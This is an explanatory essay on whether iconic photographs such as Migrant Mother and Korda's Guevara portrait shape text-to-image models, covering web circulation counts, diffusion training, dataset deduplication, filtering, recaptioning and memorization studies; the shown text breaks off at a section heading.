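# Do Iconic Images Have an Outsized Influence on Text-to-Image Models?

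## What iconic images are, and what it would mean for them to influence a model

Text-to-image models produce a picture from a written request, or prompt. Their developers train them on very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly gathered from the web. Most pictures on the web appear in only a few places, but some appear on tens of thousands of pages. Among these are iconic images, which are widely reproduced pictures that many people recognise and that have come to stand for an event, an era or an idea. One might expect iconic images to influence the models heavily, but researchers have only recently begun to check, and the early results are mixed.

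Dorothea Lange's *Migrant Mother*, taken in 1936 during the Great Depression, shows a woman with a lined, anxious face holding one hand near her chin while two children lean on her shoulders and hide their faces. In *The Iconicity of the Generated Image*, Van Noord and Garcia (2025) gave the photograph's title to two versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models that anyone can download and run. Neither version produced anything close to Lange's picture. They report that the word "migrant" dominated the results, and the models drew people with dark skin every time. Yet the photograph does appear in the kind of data such models learn from. Van Noord and Garcia found it, along with the other 25 famous news photographs in their study, in LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned web pictures.

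### What makes a picture iconic

The usual definition comes from the study of news photography. Hariman and Lucaites (2015), in *Icons, Iconicity, and Cultural Critique*, set four conditions for an iconic photograph. People widely recognise and remember it, they take it to represent a historically significant event, it stirs strong emotion, and it appears repeatedly across different media, genres and topics. Many news photographs meet one or two of these conditions, but very few meet all four. Their examples include *Migrant Mother*, the marines raising a flag on Iwo Jima, and the man standing before a column of tanks in Beijing.

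In 1998, David Perlmutter, a scholar of photojournalism, proposed criteria for iconic images that other writers still use. *The Computational Memorability of Iconic Images* (Saleh and van Noord, 2022) lists six: the event is important, the picture can represent the whole event, the media promote the picture as famous, they display it prominently, they repeat it across outlets, and it touches a primordial theme such as good against evil. Three of these concern what editors do with a picture after it is taken. A photograph can fall short on one criterion and still be iconic. *Falling Man*, which shows a person falling from the World Trade Center, represents the September 11 attacks less fully than the photograph of the plane hitting the tower, but both are iconic.

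Perlmutter also distinguished discrete icons from generic ones. A discrete icon is a single famous picture, such as *Tank Man*, the Beijing photograph. A generic icon is a familiar type of scene with no single original, such as a polar bear on melting ice. Researchers can count the copies of a discrete icon and compare a model's output with the original. They cannot do this with a generic icon, because any influence it had would come from thousands of different pictures that look alike. Van Noord and Garcia therefore studied only discrete icons, though they suspect that image generators may have developed generic icons of their own.

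Cartoonists, advertisers and other photographers also borrow the composition or subject of iconic images, a practice researchers call intericonicity. The result is a new picture, whereas a near-duplicate is the original with changes only to its size, crop, colour or compression, or with small additions. Both end up on the web, and a model could learn the look of the original from either, so counting only exact copies misses part of an icon's presence there.

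Saleh and van Noord ran the same 26 photographs through MemNet, a neural network that predicts from the picture alone how likely people are to remember it. MemNet was trained on 60,000 pictures that volunteers had tried to recognise in a long stream. Most of the icons scored in the lower half, both against that general collection and against pictures from the *New York Times*. *Migrant Mother* was an exception, ranking third of the 26, probably because a face fills so much of the frame. MemNet doesn't account for the history behind a picture and may underrate the effect of strong emotion, but the result suggests that people remember icons largely because they see them often and because of what they mean, more than because of how they look. A model trained on web data may also be shown a picture many times, but it doesn't learn the history behind it as people do.

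### Counting the copies

The best available figure for how often icons appear online comes from Smits and Ros (2020), *Quantifying Iconicity in 940K Online Circulations of 26 Iconic Photographs*. They took the 26 photographs from a review of the academic literature on icons, and van Noord and Garcia later reused the set. They uploaded a version of each photograph to Google's Cloud Vision service, which returns the addresses of web pages that contain full or partial matches. Because the service limits the number of results and favours recent pages, they then searched again using the matching pictures. These slightly different versions led to more pages, many of them older.

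*Dataset and trained models* (2020), which accompanies the data, describes the rest of the procedure. The researchers repeated the uploads until no new addresses turned up. Between rounds they checked the pictures by hand, because uploading one that showed an icon beside an unrelated photograph would bring in copies of that photograph too. A simple matching program then removed pictures that shared fewer than ten distinctive points with the original. The researchers deliberately kept variations, such as painted versions of the Che Guevara portrait.

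The total came to 947,269 circulations, very unevenly spread. *A Man on the Moon*, the 1969 photograph of Buzz Aldrin, had 186,921. *Guerrillero heroico*, Alberto Korda's portrait of Guevara, had 108,288, and *Migrant Mother* had 41,697. Hou Bo's picture of the founding of the People's Republic of China had the fewest, 2,865, about one sixty-fifth of the moon photograph's figure. Three pictures account for two-fifths of the total. An image can therefore be iconic without being copied enormously often.

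Smits and Ros note that nobody outside Google knows what share of the web the service covers or what share of its matches it returns, and that the data omit pages that had vanished by the time of the search. Saleh and van Noord found crops, colour changes, book covers, collages and memes in the collection, along with some pictures that do not show the icon at all. The figures are good for comparing icons, but they are rough as counts of copies and do not measure what any model was trained on.

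Smits and Ros also studied the words around the pictures on English-language pages. Almost every photograph had one cluster of pages that discussed the historical event and another full of meme vocabulary, and most had a third about photography and fame. This matters for a model that learns from pictures paired with text, because forty thousand copies of *Migrant Mother* will not all have the caption "Migrant Mother".

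### How a diffusion model learns and draws

Stable Diffusion and many of its successors are diffusion models. The training method is to spoil pictures on purpose and teach a neural network to repair them. A training program draws a captioned picture from the dataset, picks a noise level at random, and mixes the picture with random static:

noisy picture = a × picture + b × noise

At low noise levels a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, so the picture barely changes. At the highest level only static remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise. The training loss for that example is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise actually added. The program slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss, then picks another picture. Flow matching, a closely related method used in Stable Diffusion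 3.5, starts from the same kind of mixture, as *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) explains, but fixes the two ends so that the path runs from pure noise to the clean picture.

To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. Van Noord and Garcia used 20 steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The broad layout settles first and the fine detail later, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as a gradual refinement. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so one picture is weak evidence of how a model behaves. Van Noord and Garcia generated 50 pictures for each prompt and model.

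Doing all this on full-size pictures would take a great deal of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach et al., 2021) reduced the computation by working on a compressed version of the picture, and Stable Diffusion grew out of that work. An encoder first shrinks the picture. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell. Noise is added and removed on that grid, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into a picture.

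A text encoder turns each word or word fragment of the prompt into a list of numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the older of the two versions in van Noord and Garcia's study, uses the text encoder from a model called CLIP, which also has an encoder for pictures. CLIP's developers trained the two encoders together on captioned web pictures, aiming to give a picture and its own caption similar lists of numbers (embeddings), and a picture and another picture's caption dissimilar ones. The standard measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because pictures and texts share one space, the makers of LAION could use CLIP to filter out pictures whose captions did not fit. Researchers also use it to measure how alike two pictures are in content. It is much better at detecting that two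 pictures both show a soldier with a flag than at detecting that one is a copy of the other.

Inside the network, the words act on the picture through cross-attention. Each cell of the grid produces a query, a list of numbers that describes what is forming there. Each word supplies a key and a value, which carries the content. The network scores every cell's query against every word's key, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes each cell the weighted average of the words' values. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, similarly describes the layer's output as a mixture of text embeddings, weighted by how strongly they correlate with features of the image. In a prompt for a woman holding a child, the cells where a face is forming can draw mostly on "woman". Some newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, process words and picture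 in a joint attention step, but the principle is similar.

A text-to-image model processes a photograph's title like any other text. The words "migrant" and "mother" each appear in millions of captions that have nothing to do with Lange. The encoder reads the two words together, so a model could learn that the pair means one particular photograph, but it would have to do so despite the many captions that link those words to other images.

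Users can also control how strongly the prompt pulls, with a setting called the guidance scale. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + scale × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

A guidance scale of 1 leaves the prompted prediction unchanged. Van Noord and Garcia used 6 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 7 for 3.5 to keep outputs close to the prompt. Rombach and colleagues found that guidance greatly improves picture quality. Guidance also tends to make outputs for the same prompt more alike. It strengthens whatever the model already associates with the prompt, so if the model associates "Migrant Mother" mostly with migrants in general, a higher scale will push the outputs further toward migrants in general.

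*Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2024) describes training as drawing examples from the dataset, and the total loss is an average over the whole dataset. If k of the N captioned pictures in a dataset are the same photograph, that photograph supplies k of the N terms in the average. A picture with a thousand copies is therefore used to adjust the network about a thousand times as often as a unique picture. This extra weight in the loss doesn't translate directly into influence on the output. Once the network has become good at repairing a particular picture, its error on that picture is small and further copies change little. The network also learns to repair the picture when given its captions, which may not be the words a user later types.

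### Why the answer is not obvious

One simple reason to expect a large influence is that iconic images are on the web in huge numbers, training data comes from the web, and repetition adds weight in training. People who make pictures draw on the famous ones they have seen, and a model trained on the same pictures might do something similar. A title alone can also be enough to evoke a famous image. In *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) note that the prompt "The Dark Side of the Moon" typically produces prisms and rainbows, as on the 1973 Pink Floyd album cover, although the prompt doesn't mention a prism or the band. They also searched a large collection of real prompts and found titles from their list of 767 famous works in about 6% of them. Some of those matches may be accidental, since they had removed titles containing names and many of the remaining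 titles consist of everyday words.

One argument against an outsized influence is that dataset builders remove repeated pictures (deduplication) and filter out others, so a photograph with 40,000 copies online may have far fewer by the time training begins. Cetinic has argued that deduplication, which developers use to stop models from reproducing their training pictures, may also erase cultural associations worth keeping. Another argument is that nothing in the training data marks an iconic image as more important than any other. *A survey of computational methods for iconic image analysis* (van Noord, 2022) treats icons as the images whose meaning goes furthest beyond what is visible in them. *Tank Man*, for example, moves people because they know what happened in Beijing in 1989, but its caption in the training data may not mention those events.

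Neither argument settles much without measurements. The expectation of a large influence is based on the number of copies on the web rather than the number a model saw. The appeal to missing context is also incomplete, because a model can reproduce a photograph without understanding why it matters. If enough copies survive with consistent captions, a model could learn a photograph through repetition, whereas people remember it for its meaning. In van Noord and Garcia's test of the 26 news photographs, most of the icons had no obvious influence, but a few clearly did.

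### Which influence, and compared with what

"Influence" can mean at least three things here, and each needs its own test. An icon may shape the output when a prompt names it, when a prompt describes its content without naming it, or when a prompt isn't meant to evoke it at all. In the third case, for example, requests for a kiss in the street would repeatedly produce pictures with a sailor in them. Van Noord and Garcia tested descriptions and names, with the names given both alone and in the phrase "A photograph of". All their prompts were aimed at an icon, so the results cannot show whether icons affect the other images a model generates, which is arguably the most interesting possibility.

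Stable Diffusion did not produce a recognisable Guevara when given only the title of Korda's photograph, *Guerrillero heroico*, but it did when given the description "Photograph of Argentine revolutionary Che Guevara". A researcher who tested only titles would therefore report that one of the most copied photographs on the web had left no visible trace. One who tested only descriptions would report a success, but the web holds many other photographs of Guevara, so the likeness might owe a lot to Korda's portrait or very little. To test whether the portrait influences images when it isn't asked for, one would have to request, say, a young rebel or a political poster, and see whether the beret and distant gaze from Korda's portrait appeared anyway.

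"Outsized" also needs a baseline, and one candidate is the picture's share of the training data. If all 108,288 circulations of the Guevara portrait had gone into LAION-5B, they would make up about one picture in 46,000. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every thousand outputs, over prompts of all kinds, showed some trace of the portrait. Its influence would then be about 46 times its share of the data, though a casual user would never notice it.

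The portrait can also be compared with an ordinary picture that has just as many copies, perhaps a product photograph that thousands of online shops use. If that picture left traces equally often, the portrait's influence would no longer look outsized, because repetition alone would explain it. Van Noord and Garcia instead had in mind a comparison with the influence that icons have on pictures made by people. That is probably the most natural standard for a historian of photography, and the hardest to quantify.

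The one-in-46,000 figure is also based on the generous assumption that every copy Smits and Ros found on the web became a training example. Google's service missed an unknown number of copies, and dataset builders may have discarded many of the ones it found.

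## What training data contains after copying, deduplication and filtering

LAION-5B is public, so it is the easiest training set in which to trace a photograph from the web. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected pictures that had alt text, the short description that web authors attach to a picture for screen readers and search engines. This step excluded any copy of *Tank Man* without alt text. They discarded pictures with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, then used CLIP to score how well each remaining picture matched its text. They kept English pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.28 and all other pairs with at least 0.26. Of about 50 billion pictures, 5.85 billion remained.

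The CLIP step filters on captions as well as pictures, which could affect which copies of an icon survive. A copy of Korda's portrait captioned "Che Guevara" would probably pass, but one captioned "Guerrillero heroico" would pass only if CLIP connected that title with the picture. The surviving captions may therefore name the subject more often than they give the photograph's title. This is a guess, since Schuhmann and colleagues did not test the step on famous pictures.

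Van Noord and Garcia do not report how many times each of the 26 photographs they found in LAION-5B appears there. A photograph's presence in LAION-5B also doesn't guarantee that a model was trained on it. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, the Stable Diffusion project used three subsets: the English pairs, a high-resolution set, and a set of pictures that a program had rated as attractive. A photograph could be in the full collection but largely missing from the last two.

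### How large a share an icon could have

The circulations that Smits and Ros counted, which *Distant reading 940,000 online circulations of 26 iconic photographs* dates to between 1995 and 2020, average about 36,000 per photograph. Suppose that all of them had ended up in LAION-5B. An average icon would then appear 36,000 times as often as a picture that occurs once, and it would still make up only about 0.0006% of the collection:

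36,000 ÷ 5,850,000,000 ≈ 0.000006, or one picture in about 160,000

The moon photograph would reach one in 31,000, and all 26 photographs together about one in 6,200. People will expect a huge influence if they consider only the first comparison, and none if they consider only the second.

This is a generous upper bound for the copies that Smits and Ros found, because only about 12% of the pictures that Schuhmann and colleagues started with ended up in LAION-5B. If copies of iconic images were kept at that average rate, about 4,200 of the 36,000 would remain, or one picture in 1.4 million.

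A picture that occurs once is also a rather weak comparison for an iconic image, because ordinary pictures get copied too. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) covers more than 8 billion pictures from Pinterest, a site where people collect and repost images. About 64% of them had at least one near-duplicate. The groups of copies had six members on average, but the most common size was two, and a few groups were enormous. Earlier surveys of other collections found rates between 13% and 34%, so Pinterest is probably more repetitive than most of the web.

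Some pictures are copied many times without being famous. *Large e-retailer image dataset for visual search and product classification* (2019) describes 12 million product pictures from one online shop, where different resellers often use the same picture for the same product. One picture appeared 16,643 times, or about once in every 720 pictures, a far larger share than any icon could have of LAION-5B. Such a picture could serve as a baseline for an icon that is copied equally often.

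### The audit of LAION-2B

*On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Simon and colleagues, 2023) measured the repetition in the English part of LAION-5B, which has 2.32 billion image-text pairs. Comparing every picture with every other would have taken far too long. LAION had already computed a CLIP embedding for each picture, so the researchers trained small networks to shorten these lists of numbers, then rounded the results heavily to save memory. They sorted the shortened embeddings into 65,536 groups and searched only the closest groups for each picture's nearest neighbours.

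Rounding distorts the distances, so that even a picture and its own rounded version end up some way apart. But exact copies all suffer the same distortion. The researchers therefore treated picture y as a duplicate of picture x when y's distance from x was almost the same as x's distance from its own rounded version:

|d(x, x) − d(x, y)| ÷ d(x, x) < 0.01

Here d(x, y) is the distance from the embedding of x to the rounded embedding of y. The whole job took several days on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

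Three versions of the method flagged 625, 640 and 682 million pictures as duplicates. Webster and colleagues round this to "roughly 700 million", or about a third of the set, though 27% to 29% is closer to their counts. They also compared the uncompressed embeddings of 100,000 flagged pictures, which confirmed 91% or 92% of them as duplicates. Removing false positives at that rate would leave between 570 and 620 million. The method also misses some duplicates, as the researchers acknowledge, because they wanted to find many quickly rather than find them all. The check relied on CLIP, so some of the confirmed duplicates may be different pictures of the same thing. About 30% is a reasonable estimate, with a fair amount of uncertainty in both directions.

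Webster and colleagues do not sort the duplicates by type, so their audit doesn't show whether icons are among the most repeated pictures. Their examples include a picture of Sylvester Stallone with a German caption about new *Rambo* and *Rocky* films. They also show one picture with more than 5,000 copies and another with about 2,000, though these may be among the same examples. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) searched 8 million pictures from LAION-2B for groups of duplicates, but the sample was a consecutive slice in which pictures from the same websites are grouped together. Such a sample is useful for finding large groups, but it is a poor guide to what is typical. From this limited evidence, I think publicity pictures, product photographs and stock graphics outnumber historic photographs among the most repeated pictures, but a proper tally could easily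 change that.

### How deduplication works, and what escapes it

The simplest way to remove repeated pictures is to compare the files themselves. This catches identical files only, and a copy that someone has resized or saved again gets through. To catch near-duplicates as well, developers compare embeddings. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A neural network turns every picture into an embedding.
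2. A program sorts the embeddings into clusters, so that similar pictures mostly land together.
3. Within each cluster, the program looks for pairs whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.
4. It keeps one picture from each group of matches and deletes the rest.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper that introduced Stable Diffusion 3, describes deduplication in unusual detail. Its developers used SSCD, a network built for detecting copies, and sorted their pictures into 16,000 clusters. Their program takes a picture, marks every picture above a similarity threshold as a duplicate of it, and moves on to the next unmarked picture. Suppose a cluster contains the full *Migrant Mother*, a version cropped to the mother and one child, and a tight crop of the face. If the program starts with the full picture, and it matches the first crop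 but not the second, the program deletes the first crop and never looks for that crop's duplicates. The face crop stays in the data, even though it closely resembles the deleted crop. Webster and colleagues' algorithm would put all three in one group, because it passes the first picture's label along the chain of matches.

The threshold matters at least as much as the algorithm. On SSCD's scale, where higher means more alike, the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 tested a threshold of 0.5, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* used 0.7, and De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic used 0.9. A photograph of a museum wall with the Guevara portrait on it might be a duplicate in one study and a separate picture in another. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) set its threshold to keep a chosen amount of data, 63% of a LAION sample, so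 the desired size of the dataset determined what counted as a copy.

If all 36,000 copies were near-duplicates and the program caught every one, a single picture would remain, and the icon would have no more weight than any other picture that appears once. But posters, parodies, painted versions and tight crops can all fall below the threshold and stay in the data. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic searched an earlier LAION collection of 400 million pairs for famous works and found merchandise and derivative pictures as well as near-duplicates. They counted the merchandise and derivative pictures separately because deduplication tends to leave them in.

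If one copy in a hundred differed enough to survive deduplication, about 360 pictures of the icon would remain. If deduplication also shrank the whole collection by 30%, to about 4.1 billion, the icon's share would be one in 11 million. If one copy in ten survived, 3,600 pictures would remain, or one in 1.1 million. Both survival rates are hypothetical, but someone could measure the real one using the collection that Smits and Ros gathered, which includes altered versions.

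Deduplication would reduce a product photograph with 36,000 identical copies to a single copy. The photograph had the same weight as the icon before deduplication, but afterwards the icon would have 360 times as much, because people make parodies and paintings of icons and rarely of product photographs. Deduplication therefore reduces an icon's share of the data while possibly increasing its advantage over an equally copied ordinary picture. The surviving versions are also those that differ most from the original, so a model trained on them may learn the composition, or the beret and the gaze, without learning the exact photograph.

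### What OpenAI removed for DALL-E 2

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of deduplication by a company, describing how it prepared the training data for DALL-E 2, its 2022 text-to-image model. The data consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. Earlier internal models had sometimes reproduced training pictures exactly. To measure how often this happened, OpenAI generated pictures from 50,000 training captions and ranked them by similarity to the training picture for each caption. Staff inspected the closest matches by hand and found a few hundred copies, less than 1% of the total.

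Almost all of the copied pictures were simple vector graphics, and all of them had many near-duplicates in the data. OpenAI's example is a drawing of a clock showing one o'clock, which had near-duplicates showing two o'clock, three o'clock and so on. This suggested that removing near-duplicates might prevent the copying.

OpenAI sorted the pictures into clusters and looked for duplicates only within each cluster, because checking every pair would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. On a small sample with 1,024 clusters, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs and missed those split between clusters. Clustering a different random part of the data moves the cluster boundaries, so OpenAI repeated the clustering five times and searched all five clusters for each picture, which raised the figure to 97%. Keeping one picture from each group of duplicates removed almost a quarter of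 the dataset.

That was more than OpenAI had expected, and removing so many images might have made the model worse. The clocks, for example, may have taught it to tell the time as well as to reproduce one particular drawing. OpenAI therefore trained two models with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated version. Human evaluators slightly preferred the second model's pictures. When OpenAI repeated its search with the 50,000 captions, the second model never copied the matching training picture. OpenAI then compared each of the 50,000 outputs with the entire training set, in case the model had copied a different picture, and found no copies.

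This is good evidence that deduplication stops the copying of ordinary repeated pictures, but much weaker evidence about icons, because the search may have barely covered them. If each of the 26 photographs had the generous share calculated above, only about eight of 50,000 randomly chosen captions would belong to any of them. The search also looked only for copies, so it would not have counted a picture with Guevara's beret and gaze in a new composition. OpenAI had two models well suited to testing the influence of famous pictures, but it reports only the evaluators' general preference and the search for copies.

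### The "Starry night" objection

Cetinic (2022), in *The Myth of Culturally Agnostic AI Models*, argues that removing repeated pictures also removes cultural associations. In the Western art tradition, the title "Starry night" brings Van Gogh's painting to mind. The painting is famous, so it appears on many websites and on T-shirts, posters, stickers and home decorations. Many of those pictures come with the words "Starry night", and a model learns from this repetition to connect the words with the swirling sky. In Cetinic's view, removing the repetition to prevent copying also removes this connection.

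She supports this with pictures from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion for the same six prompts, including "Starry night", "Dark side of the moon" and "The garden of earthly delights". Stable Diffusion's pictures preserve the references, while DALL-E 2's mostly show the literal meaning of the words. The comparison is striking but can prove very little about the cause. The two models were trained on different collections, one of which is unpublished, and OpenAI had applied content filters as well as deduplication. The models also differ in design. Any of these differences could explain the result, and six prompts are too few to rule out luck or selection.

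The argument seems partly right to me because fewer repetitions should weaken an association, but the merchandise complicates it. OpenAI kept one picture from each group, and a photograph of someone wearing a Van Gogh T-shirt looks different from a scan of the painting, so many such pictures could survive with "Starry night" still in their captions. When De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic prompted Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers removed duplicates, with the titles of famous works, it also produced recognisable versions of many of them. Deduplication evidently does not remove every association, though it may weaken some. To find out how many, someone would have to give titles such as "Starry night" to two models that differ only in deduplication.

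### Filters for violence, nudity and looks

About half of the 26 iconic photographs depict killing, injury, starvation or torture, including *Saigon execution*, *Burning monk* and the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a two-year-old boy lying dead on a beach. *Accidental napalm* shows a naked child with severe burns, so either a violence filter or a nudity filter might remove it.

For DALL-E 2, OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise graphic violence and sexual content. It began with a few hundred examples of each, had people label more pictures that were hard to classify, and set the cut-off to catch nearly everything objectionable, even though this meant many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's rules. Filters this broad probably left few of the atrocity photographs in the dataset, but this is an inference, since OpenAI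 does not mention any particular photograph.

As a side effect, the filters also reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. To correct such imbalances, OpenAI gave extra weight in training to pictures that resembled the removed ones. A picture that a separate classifier judged four times as likely to come from the unfiltered data as from the filtered data would count four times. A war photograph that passed the filters might therefore have counted more than an ordinary picture.

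OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes filters for graphic sexual and violent content and for some hate symbols. OpenAI had relaxed its earlier, broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for particular categories, partly to keep more data. More news photographs of war may have stayed in the training data as a result.

Schuhmann and colleagues tagged potentially offensive pictures in LAION-5B and left it to users to remove them. The Stable Diffusion 3 paper lists a filter for sexual content but none for violence. A violence filter is therefore a less likely explanation if Stable Diffusion fails to reproduce *Saigon execution* than if DALL-E 2 does.

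Developers also filter pictures by how attractive they are, commonly using an aesthetic score that a small program predicts from each picture's CLIP embedding. For *aMUSEd* (2024), an openly released text-to-image model, developers started with a version of LAION-2B that had gone through Webster and colleagues' deduplication. They kept pictures with an aesthetic score above 4.5 and dropped those with more than a 50% probability of a watermark or a 45% probability of sexual or otherwise unsafe content. *FlowTok* (2025) reports an aesthetic cut-off of 5.0 for the main training and 6.0 for the final stage.

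Such cut-offs can remove nearly all of the pictures collected. *ROVI* (2025), a dataset for training image generators, required at least 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and an aesthetic score of 5.75. Only 4.7% of its web pictures were large enough, and only 2.1% of those scored high enough, which left about one in a thousand. At that rate, an icon with 36,000 copies would have about 36 left. Deduplication then removed another 31% of the pictures.

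Icons may do better or worse than this. Many of the 26 are grainy, black and white, or available online mainly as small scans, and picture agencies often watermark their copies. A well-lit museum reproduction of a famous painting should have far fewer of these problems. This could be one reason a model reproduces paintings more readily than news photographs, though none of these sources reports scores for either group.

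Heavy filtering can also make a model worse. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) tested an additional filter on already cleaned data. The model trained on the smaller set did worse overall, and its text-rendering score fell from 0.52 to 0.12. The developers dropped the filter to keep a broad range of pictures.

### New captions

Even when a copy survives, its original caption may be replaced, because web captions are often poor. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues show a photograph of a bathtub whose alt text advertises a plumbing website, and a quilt under an iron with the text "is he finished...just about!" For DALL-E 3, OpenAI's next model, they used recaptioning, in which another model writes a new description of each picture.

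Betker and colleagues built this captioner from a language model that receives a picture's CLIP embedding and predicts a caption word by word. They first trained it on ordinary captioned pictures, then trained it further on a small set of captions that described only the main subject and, separately, on long captions that also covered the background, colours, style and any visible text. The bathtub's long caption mentions its white finish, a wooden wall, three lamps and a potted plant. Models trained on the long captions produced images that matched detailed prompts much better. After trying several mixtures, they used 95% new captions and 5% original ones for DALL-E 3.

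A description of this kind for *Migrant Mother* could easily be "a black-and-white photograph of a worried woman with two children". Suppose that half of an icon's 36,000 copies had the title in their original captions and that the captioner never supplied it. One pass through the data would pair the picture with its title 18,000 times if training used only the original captions, but 900 times with DALL-E 3's mixture.

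*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, describes a related danger, that new captions may cause a model to forget concepts the captioner does not know. The developers therefore used equal parts of original and new captions, which would leave 9,000 of the 18,000 in the example. In a test with two smaller models, this mixture raised the overall score for following prompts from 43% to 50%. The test covered colours, positions and numbers of objects, so it could not show whether the models had forgotten any titles.

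It is unclear how many names recaptioning removes. A good captioner may well name Che Guevara or the *Mona Lisa* in its caption. If it omits the names, this would mainly affect prompts that name an icon. Prompts that describe an icon without naming it might even work better, because the model would have learned the picture from similar descriptions.

### What developers have disclosed

For most models, outsiders have to piece together what the training data contains from partial accounts. For example, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1's developers removed duplicates before training. However, the Stable Diffusion 3 paper compares against a baseline 2.1 model whose training data had only exact duplicates removed, so many near-duplicates may have remained in the released version's data too. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic could not check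 because the exact training set is not public, so they used the older LAION collection as a stand-in.

| Model | Repeated pictures | Content and quality filters | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Apparently left in | Aesthetic selection for part of the training | Web text |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Removed, but how thoroughly is unclear | Filtered subset of LAION-5B; exact contents not public | Web text (inferred) |
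| Stable Diffusion 3 | Near-duplicates removed | Sexual content, low aesthetic scores | Half original, half new |
| DALL-E 2 | Almost a quarter of the data removed | Violence and sexual content, about 5% of the data | Captions from the internet |
| DALL-E 3 | Removal inferred from DALL-E 2 | Graphic violence, sexual content, some hate symbols | 5% original, 95% new |

The table covers an earlier release of Stable Diffusion than 3.5, the newer model in van Noord and Garcia's study. The developers probably prepared the data for 3.5 in a similar way, but that is an assumption.

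Disclosures from 2025 and 2026 show that these practices have become routine. *HiDream-I1* (2025) lists filters for unsafe content, low aesthetic scores, watermarks and poor technical quality. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes much the same filters, applied after deduplication. *Mage-Flow* (2026) started with about 10 billion pairs and ended with 1.3 billion after filtering, deduplication and recaptioning. It also added pictures of rare subjects, which would reduce the share of common ones a little further. In the MOSS-Image filtering test, the model received a new caption 80% of the time.

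None of these accounts tracks a famous picture through the process, and *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that developers of text-to-image models usually do not disclose details of their training data. A developer could answer much of the question by publishing how many copies of the 26 photographs remained after each step, and with which captions.

Van Noord and Garcia suspect that data processing and training explain the weak influence of iconic images, but they did not test this. Their results give some reason to doubt it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed to produce Lange's *Migrant Mother* from its title, even though the model was trained on web captions, apparently with duplicates still in place, and the photograph contains nothing that a violence or nudity filter should catch. Aesthetic selection may have removed some copies of the photograph, but deduplication and recaptioning probably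 cannot explain the failure.

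## Which repeated pictures models can reproduce

Another possible reason for the failure with *Migrant Mother* is that many copies give a picture less influence than one would expect. The most direct evidence comes from memorization tests, in which researchers prompt a model with captions from its training data and look for outputs that are near-copies of a training picture.

### From 350,000 repeated pictures to 109 copies

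In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 would reproduce pictures that were repeated in its training data. They used CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates among 160 million training pictures, picked the 350,000 most repeated, and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. A caption that keeps producing the same picture from different starting noise suggests memorization, so they looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 outputs were nearly identical and compared those outputs with the training data.

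To decide what counted as a copy, they compared the two pictures pixel by pixel:

distance(a, b) = √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² ÷ d)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are matching colour values in the two pictures and d is the number of values. The distance is 0 for identical pictures and can't exceed 1. A heavily compressed JPEG of a picture is about 0.02 from the original. The researchers counted pictures as a match if the distance was 0.15 or less, which gave 94 matches. When they also checked the 1,000 most suspicious outputs by eye, the total rose to 109.

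That is about one in 3,200 of the most repeated pictures in the data, even with 500 attempts at each caption. The true number is probably higher, because the test would not have flagged a copy that appeared in only a few of those attempts. But on this evidence, heavy repetition very rarely leads to a near-copy.

Most of the recovered pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Nasr and colleagues warn that this overstates the number needed, because they searched only among heavily repeated pictures. A rough estimate for the icons assumes that the copies counted by Smits and Ros survived LAION's filtering at the average rate, and that the 160 million pictures were a fair sample of LAION-5B. An average icon would then have about 115 copies among the 160 million pictures, *Migrant Mother* about 130, the moon photograph about 600, and Hou Bo's photograph about 9. Many icons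 would be near the number of copies at which this test began to recover pictures, but not far above it.

Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a larger model from Google. They recovered 23 of its 1,000 most repeated training pictures, a much higher rate than for Stable Diffusion. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the top 1,000 pictures are a more extreme group than the top 350,000 used for Stable Diffusion, and Google trained Imagen for longer on a smaller dataset. When they tried the 500 pictures that least resembled the rest of the data, they even recovered three that occurred only once. The same approach recovered nothing from Stable Diffusion in 10,000 attempts.

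### Fame or mere repetition

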